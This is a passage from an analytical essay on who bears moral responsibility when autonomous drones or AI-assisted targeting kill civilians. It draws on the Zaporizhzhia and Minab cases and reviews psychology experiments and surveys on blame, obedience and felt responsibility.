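The programmers are easier to blame than most developers. A recogniser for rocket launchers has an obvious lawful use, whereas one for propane tanks will mostly find tanks that belong to civilians. The limits the Red Cross proposed in Geneva would rule out propane tanks as targets. But someone may have told the programmers to include them, and the code doesn't show who.

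Nvidia has the weakest connection to the deaths. It says it doesn't sell these computers in Russia and can't track each one through resellers. Nvidia knows that some of its products reach Russian weapons, but unlike Bruno Tesch, it can't simply stop the deliveries, because cutting off one buyer would do little while other resellers have stock. It might have a duty to look harder for suspicious orders, but that is far from being responsible for three killings.

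Russia can be responsible as a state even if nobody finds the crew. Relatives of Ukrainians killed in the war can file claims with an international register of damage in The Hague, though Russia hasn't agreed to pay them. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Ukraine and has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on the power grid. The court's prosecutors charged the commanders without having to identify everyone who launched a missile, and they could do the same for attacks by autonomous drones.

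Several people could thus plausibly be to blame for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and removing the last human didn't shield any of them from responsibility. It did remove someone who might have seen three people near the station and turned the drone away. The difficulty is identifying the people to blame, which would be nearly as hard if a Russian pilot had steered the drone by video.

### Decisions in code and decisions in people

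Outsiders know more about what the Russian drone was programmed to find than about what the American reviewers saw before the school strike in Minab. The drone's target list was stored on board, and experts could read it after several drones failed to explode. The equivalent information about the school is in classified databases and in the memories of officers who can't speak freely.

This advantage of software will disappear if Russia encrypts the next version or if all the drones explode, because investigators will have no code to read. They also can't learn from code why somebody chose propane tanks. A person in the kill chain can reveal a mistaken belief that no log would record. We know officers expected Maven to detect old records only because some of them said so. Without that testimony, investigators might have found a wrong entry in a database and looked no further.

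Wood's argument that the important decisions should come before launch fits Zaporizhzhia fairly well. The operators picked the place and the developers picked the class of object, so a good record of those two choices would be enough to assign most of the blame. Minab suggests that the important decisions also come before launch in many strikes that people approve. The decisive choices there concerned the database, the staff and the pace, and some were made months or years before anyone approved the target. An army could record who made each of these decisions whether or not it keeps a human at the end of the kill chain.

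Three cases can't show whether humans or machines make more wrongful strikes. American forces had struck about 13,000 targets in Iran after a month, but nobody has published how many were mistakes. Nor do we know how many autonomous drones Russia has launched, or how many found their intended targets. Without these figures, we can't make Heller's comparison between machines and soldiers. The cases also became public for unusual reasons, such as officers who talked and drones that didn't explode. If an autonomous weapon kills people in a remote place and destroys itself completely, investigators may never learn that it was autonomous.

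The Pentagon's report could show whether anyone opened a recent image of the school in Minab in the two days before the strike. If a reviewer looked at one and missed the football pitch, the reviewer made a serious mistake, but if nobody looked because the schedule left no time, the blame belongs mostly to whoever set the schedule.

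## Experiments and surveys on blame and felt responsibility

Most people who heard about the strikes in Minab and Zaporizhzhia had to decide whom to blame after reading a few paragraphs of news. Psychologists put volunteers in a similar position by describing an invented strike and asking who is responsible. They change only whether a person or a machine fires, to see how that affects whom or what volunteers blame. Other researchers ask volunteers to order or deliver electric shocks, then ask how responsible they feel.

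These experiments can't show who deserves blame, because a large majority can blame somebody who did nothing wrong. But they may help predict what happens after a strike. Public blame can influence whom a minister dismisses, and a commander who doesn't feel responsible for a drone may check it less carefully.

### When a machine replaces the pilot

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example into a short story. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read about an experienced human pilot, and others about an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7. After Kneer and Christen excluded people who failed an attention test or answered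 too quickly, 307 participants remained.

Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was a machine. The difference was similar in all three countries, at about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the United States and Germany, the average rating of the general's responsibility was clearly above the scale's midpoint only when the pilot was a machine. Japanese participants held the general responsible in both versions.

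Participants also held the machine responsible. On average, they rated its responsibility 0.89 standard deviations below the human pilot's but still above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants mostly didn't.

Removing the pilot therefore concentrated responsibility on the general to some extent, but the general who sent the machine still got a lower rating than the human pilot did. Kneer and Christen also averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, and found no significant difference between the two versions. In one version, however, one of the two averaged ratings belongs to a machine, which can't apologise, resign or go to prison. If we count only the humans, participants assigned less responsibility when the machine flew.

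Kneer and Christen later write that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system instead of another human. But their participants rated the general as more responsible after sending a machine than after sending a human pilot. The statement makes sense only if it compares the general who sent the machine with the human pilot. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. That result conflicts more directly with the general's higher rating. People may be readier to call a superior responsible than to punish one, or the result may depend on the task.

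People probably blamed the machine more because the story described an AI that made its own decisions and committed an atrocity. The invented drone that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher might get a much lower rating. Participants also had no way to blame the AI's developer, because Kneer and Christen didn't ask about one.

In a survey experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), participants still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, and they also attributed responsibility to its designers and programmers. Automation in this experiment spread responsibility to more people without excusing the leaders. Walsh ran it years before most people had used an AI system, so participants today might see the machine or its makers differently.

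In 2019 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published *AI in the Sky*, three experiments about a dilemma in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, and only 51 percent were comfortable judging the drone. Among those who were comfortable making the judgment, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, whether the pilot, the AI or the drone was deciding.

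Participants blamed humans and machines differently, however. They tended to blame the human pilot less for launching than for cancelling, and the difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues suggested that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so a pilot who launches with superiors' approval has an excuse that a machine lacks. The American investigators who cleared the Patriot crews accepted a similar excuse. If the public does too, replacing the pilot with a machine removes that excuse. But these experiments mainly compared blame for whoever made the decision, so they don't show whether superiors would be blamed more.

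### Does blaming one party let another off?

People may judge blame as though it were a fixed sum, even if it isn't. Two groups of researchers got conflicting results on whether they do.

Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, gave participants stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In their third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the other was a person or a machine, roughly as if they had a fixed amount of blame to divide. But *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which covers harmful decisions by algorithms, reports that people who blamed the AI system blamed its developers more.

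The two results may address different questions. A harsh person may blame both the software and the developer more than a lenient person does, but still blame the developer a little less after learning that the machine did something outrageous. If so, a government can't assume that a public angry at the drone will blame the commander less, although new evidence against the drone might still reduce that blame.

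Findings also conflict on whether people treat machines like humans at all. In the first two studies by Meier and colleagues, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. Kneer and Christen found a large difference between blame for humans and machines in a military story, and Malle and colleagues found that the difference depended on the decision. A difference specific to war could disappear in an average that includes cars and hospitals. Participants may also have imagined the machines differently. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people first decide whether it makes sense to blame a machine, and only then decide how much. An average that includes people who reject the idea will be lower than one that leaves them out.

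In the earlier Uber and Tesla cases, a person was supposed to supervise the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), using stories in which a car kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than they blamed a human in the same role.

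The operator of the invented drone would be in this second situation after confirming a strike on a lorry. The recogniser would have made the first mistake and the operator would have failed to correct it, so the public might well blame the recogniser less. This gives some support to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though the human drivers in these stories had made mistakes. Without an operator, only the recogniser would have made a mistake in the attack itself, and people would probably blame it more.

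Blaming the machine wouldn't necessarily protect its makers. Awad and colleagues found that participants gave similar blame ratings to the car and to its representatives, such as the company and the programmer. They suggest that some people who blame a car may really mean the company. Others may mean only that the car caused the death, as we might blame a forest fire for destroying a town without thinking that anyone should be punished. We can't tell from a single rating of the machine whether people hold one of these views or think the car itself deserves blame.

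### Giving an order and carrying it out

The psychologist Emilie Caspar has run a series of experiments on how responsible people feel when they give or follow orders. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, recruited young women in groups of three, who took turns as the commander, the agent who pressed the keys, and the victim. Sometimes the agent chose whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and earned five cents for each one. At other times the commander decided, and both earned five cents per shock.

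Caspar and colleagues measured feelings of responsibility by having participants rate how responsible they felt and estimate the delay between the agent's key press and a tone that sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. Earlier experiments had shown that people judge this delay to be shorter when they press a key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger. Many psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects.

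In the first experiment, with 35 participants after one exclusion, agents judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. The commanders' guesses hardly changed, averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, the agent lost some sense of agency and the commander didn't gain any. Caspar and colleagues call this result "socially pessimistic".

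In the ratings, by contrast, commanders put their own responsibility at 81.5 percent, almost as high as the 89 percent reported by agents who had chosen freely. Agents under orders put theirs at 41 percent. This suggests that responsibility passed from the person who pressed the key to the person who gave the order.

A second experiment, with 31 participants, included something closer to an unpredictable weapon. The commander now sent instructions by pressing a key marked "shock" or "no shock". In one version, the agent's screen showed the commander's instruction. In another, the screen showed a randomly chosen instruction, and everyone knew this. In a third, the agent could ignore the instruction.

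| What determined whether the victim got a shock | Commander's felt responsibility | Agent's felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | 42% | 83% |
| The commander's choice | 90% | 37% |
| Chance, after the commander pressed a key | 64% | 36% |

In this small experiment, when the decision moved from the agent to the commander, the feeling of responsibility moved with it. The two ratings add up to 125 percent in the first row and 127 in the second, though participants weren't dividing up a total, so the sums are only a rough guide. When chance came between the commander and the shock, the commander's rating fell by 26 points and the agent's didn't rise, so the sum dropped to 100.

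The commanders' rating was still 64 percent, even though their choice of key made no difference to the victim. Himmelreich thinks people should answer for the risks they choose to impose, but these commanders had hardly any choice, because the experiment required them to press a key. They may have felt responsible just for taking part. An officer who launches a drone that errs once in 100 launches has far more influence over the result than they did, and might well feel almost as responsible as an officer whose weapon never errs.

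In the first experiment, participants were slightly harsher as commanders than as free agents, ordering an average of 31.6 shocks in 60 trials and delivering 29.2 on their own. In the second, they were harsher as free agents, delivering 36.3 shocks and ordering 31.3. Caspar and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal. They suspect that agents in the second experiment could hide behind the commander's instructions because victims couldn't tell which of them had decided. They thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, but it would be worth testing, because people who are bombed can seldom tell who made the decision either.

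### When a robot presses the button

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had participants decide whether a victim in another room should receive a mildly painful shock. Either a human agent or a simple mechanical device then pressed the button. In a third condition, participants passed on the experimenter's orders to a human agent.

| Participant's role | First study (38 people) | Second study (48 people) |
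|---|---|---|
| Deciding, with a robot pressing the button | 82% | 86% |
| Deciding, with a human pressing the button | 81% | 76% |
| Passing on an order to a human | 56% | 56% |

The figures are average ratings of felt responsibility. In the second study, participants felt about 10 points more responsible when a robot carried out their decision than when a human did, but the first study showed no clear difference. In both studies, passing on somebody else's order had a much larger effect and lowered the rating. An officer's authority to decide may therefore affect how responsible the officer feels more than whether a soldier or a machine fires the weapon.

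Participants ordered about the same number of shocks whether a robot or a human delivered them, roughly 24 out of 60 in the first study and 22.5 in the second. Brain recordings in the second study showed a stronger response to the victim's shocks when the robot delivered them, which Caspar and colleagues connect with empathy for pain. Brain scans in the first study showed no significant difference between the robot and the human, but with 23 usable participants they could have detected only a large one.

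These studies don't test the main reason to keep an operator, which is that the operator can stop a wrongful strike. The human agent worked for the experimenters and always obeyed, and participants knew this, so replacing the agent with a robot removed no chance of preventing a shock. The operator of the hypothetical drone, by contrast, stops nine out of ten wrongful strikes.

The participants who passed on orders were in a better position to refuse. Ten of the 40 people recruited for the first study, and ten of the 48 in the second, sometimes told the agent not to deliver a shock that the experimenter had ordered. A machine in their place would have passed on every order. These volunteers lost five cents by refusing and may have felt some embarrassment, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may face a court-martial. Soldiers might refuse much less often, although they might refuse more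 often if the order is to kill somebody.

In a different kind of experiment, people did behave worse with a machine involved. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a game in which participants shared money with another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. Caspar's robot only pressed the button the participant had chosen, so nobody could easily pretend that it had made the decision. A commander who sends out a drone that selects its own targets could pretend this more easily.

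### What the judged time measures

Judged time seems attractive as a measure because people can't easily fake it. Participants who have just had somebody shocked for five cents know they ought to feel responsible, and may say they do even if they don't. Caspar and colleagues offer this as a reason why their commanders rated their responsibility highly but didn't judge the delay to be shorter.

Critics doubt that judged time measures a sense of agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also judge the delay to be shorter when they watch a machine press the key, provided they believe the key causes the effect. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar shortening when participants kept still and watched a virtual hand press a button. If watching is enough, the shorter estimates may reflect seeing a cause and its effect rather than a sense of having produced either. In 2014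 John Dewey and Günther Knoblich found that people's time judgements didn't correlate with their explicit ratings of agency.

Caspar's own results add to this doubt. In the 2022 study, participants' time judgements were no different when they made the decision themselves than when they passed on an order, although their responsibility ratings differed by 20 to 30 points. I think the more likely explanation is that judged time isn't sensitive to who made the decision. The alternative is that people who decide to hurt somebody have no stronger sense of causing the harm than a messenger does, and exaggerate when asked.

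The experiments also have practical problems. In the second 2018 experiment, commanders judged a longer and more variable delay than agents did, because theirs included the agent's reaction time. The 2022 study had no usable time data for 20 of its 48 participants. Fourteen of them had ordered almost no shocks or almost nothing but shocks, which left too few trials to compare. The analysis therefore excluded many of the participants who seemed most certain about what to do.

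None of this shows that people under orders are lying when they say they feel less responsible. For questions about a chain of command, I would give the ratings more weight than the time judgements, although people have reasons to give a socially acceptable answer.

### Cadets, privates and advice from an AI

Most of these volunteers were young civilians with no training in giving or refusing orders. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran similar experiments with members of the Belgian armed forces. In the first, 39 civilian students judged the delay to be shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders, as usual. For 38 first-year officer cadets, choosing freely made no difference, mainly because their judgments after free choices resembled those made under orders. It didn't matter whether an army captain in uniform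 or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

The second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Only the senior cadets showed the difference that the civilians had shown. Caspar and colleagues suggest that armies may weaken soldiers' sense of agency by training them to obey, and may restore it in officers by training them to be accountable.

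The evidence for this is thin, although the finding would be good news for anyone who wants to rely on commanders once the operator has gone. The researchers tested different people at one point in time rather than following the same cadets through training. The senior cadets had university degrees and the privates generally didn't. When participants chose freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the junior cadets. Under orders, the three groups' time judgements didn't differ significantly, so officer training had no visible effect on them in the situation where a soldier might most need to refuse. All these comparisons depend on the disputed measure.

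A later brain-scanning study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to spare somebody else. An army that keeps a human in the kill chain so that somebody can refuse orders may need to train that person specifically to refuse.

Adriana Salatino's experiments are closer to a drone operator's work. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) developed a simulation and tested it on 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets saw a grid with 100 groups of allied soldiers and, in two thirds of the trials, one enemy. If they didn't attack the enemy, five allies died. If they did, they might kill nearby allies. The cadets received either no help from a computer, information about the risk, or a recommendation.

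In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had cadets make this kind of decision alone, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. The AI influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but their time judgements suggested a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases than in the easy ones.

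A person can therefore remain in the loop, make the final decision and still feel less responsible for it. That feeling may be partly accurate, since operators who usually follow a good machine do contribute less to what the system does, as measured by Douer and Meyer's ResQu. But an operator who feels less responsible may check less carefully. The cadets were also still the only people in the simulation who could order an attack.

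An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, seems to contradict Salatino's result. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without an AI that helped them interpret what they saw, and the AI made no significant difference to their choices. But the situations were fairly simple, and the participants trusted their own eyes. Salatino's cadets faced a dilemma and had to judge a risk they couldn't see directly. Officers who approve targets from a list are in a situation more like the cadets', which suggests that an AI's advice would influence them too.

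These volunteers all knew that nobody would die. The shocks were real but mild, the victims had agreed to them, and in several of the experiments everyone took a turn as the victim. An officer in a war may be exhausted, frightened or angry, and may have done the same job hundreds of times. Any of these could change how responsible the officer feels, and no laboratory can ethically reproduce them.

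### What the public and soldiers think of the weapons

Surveys usually ask whether people want autonomous weapons, not whom they would blame. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) describes an early survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed such weapons, with nearly 40 percent of all respondents strongly opposed, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them.

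Most of the military personnel in that survey were also opposed, even though autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger, according to Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Michael Horowitz ran a similar survey and argued in 2016 that the public was less hostile than it had appeared, and that opinions depended on the circumstances. Both surveys were done before autonomous drones killed people in Ukraine, and soldiers who have fought with or against these drones may have changed their minds in either direction.

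Newer experiments help explain why people object. According to *Algorithmic Aversion*, the attitudes of a large sample of Americans depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more errors than human-controlled ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and it didn't matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

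People who care mainly about errors might accept the kind of weapon Simpson and Müller defend, which kills fewer civilians than soldiers would but sometimes leaves nobody to blame. They might also change their minds after a single terrible mistake. An army that wants public support therefore has a reason to measure how often its drones hit the wrong people, but also a reason to keep the error rate secret if it is high.
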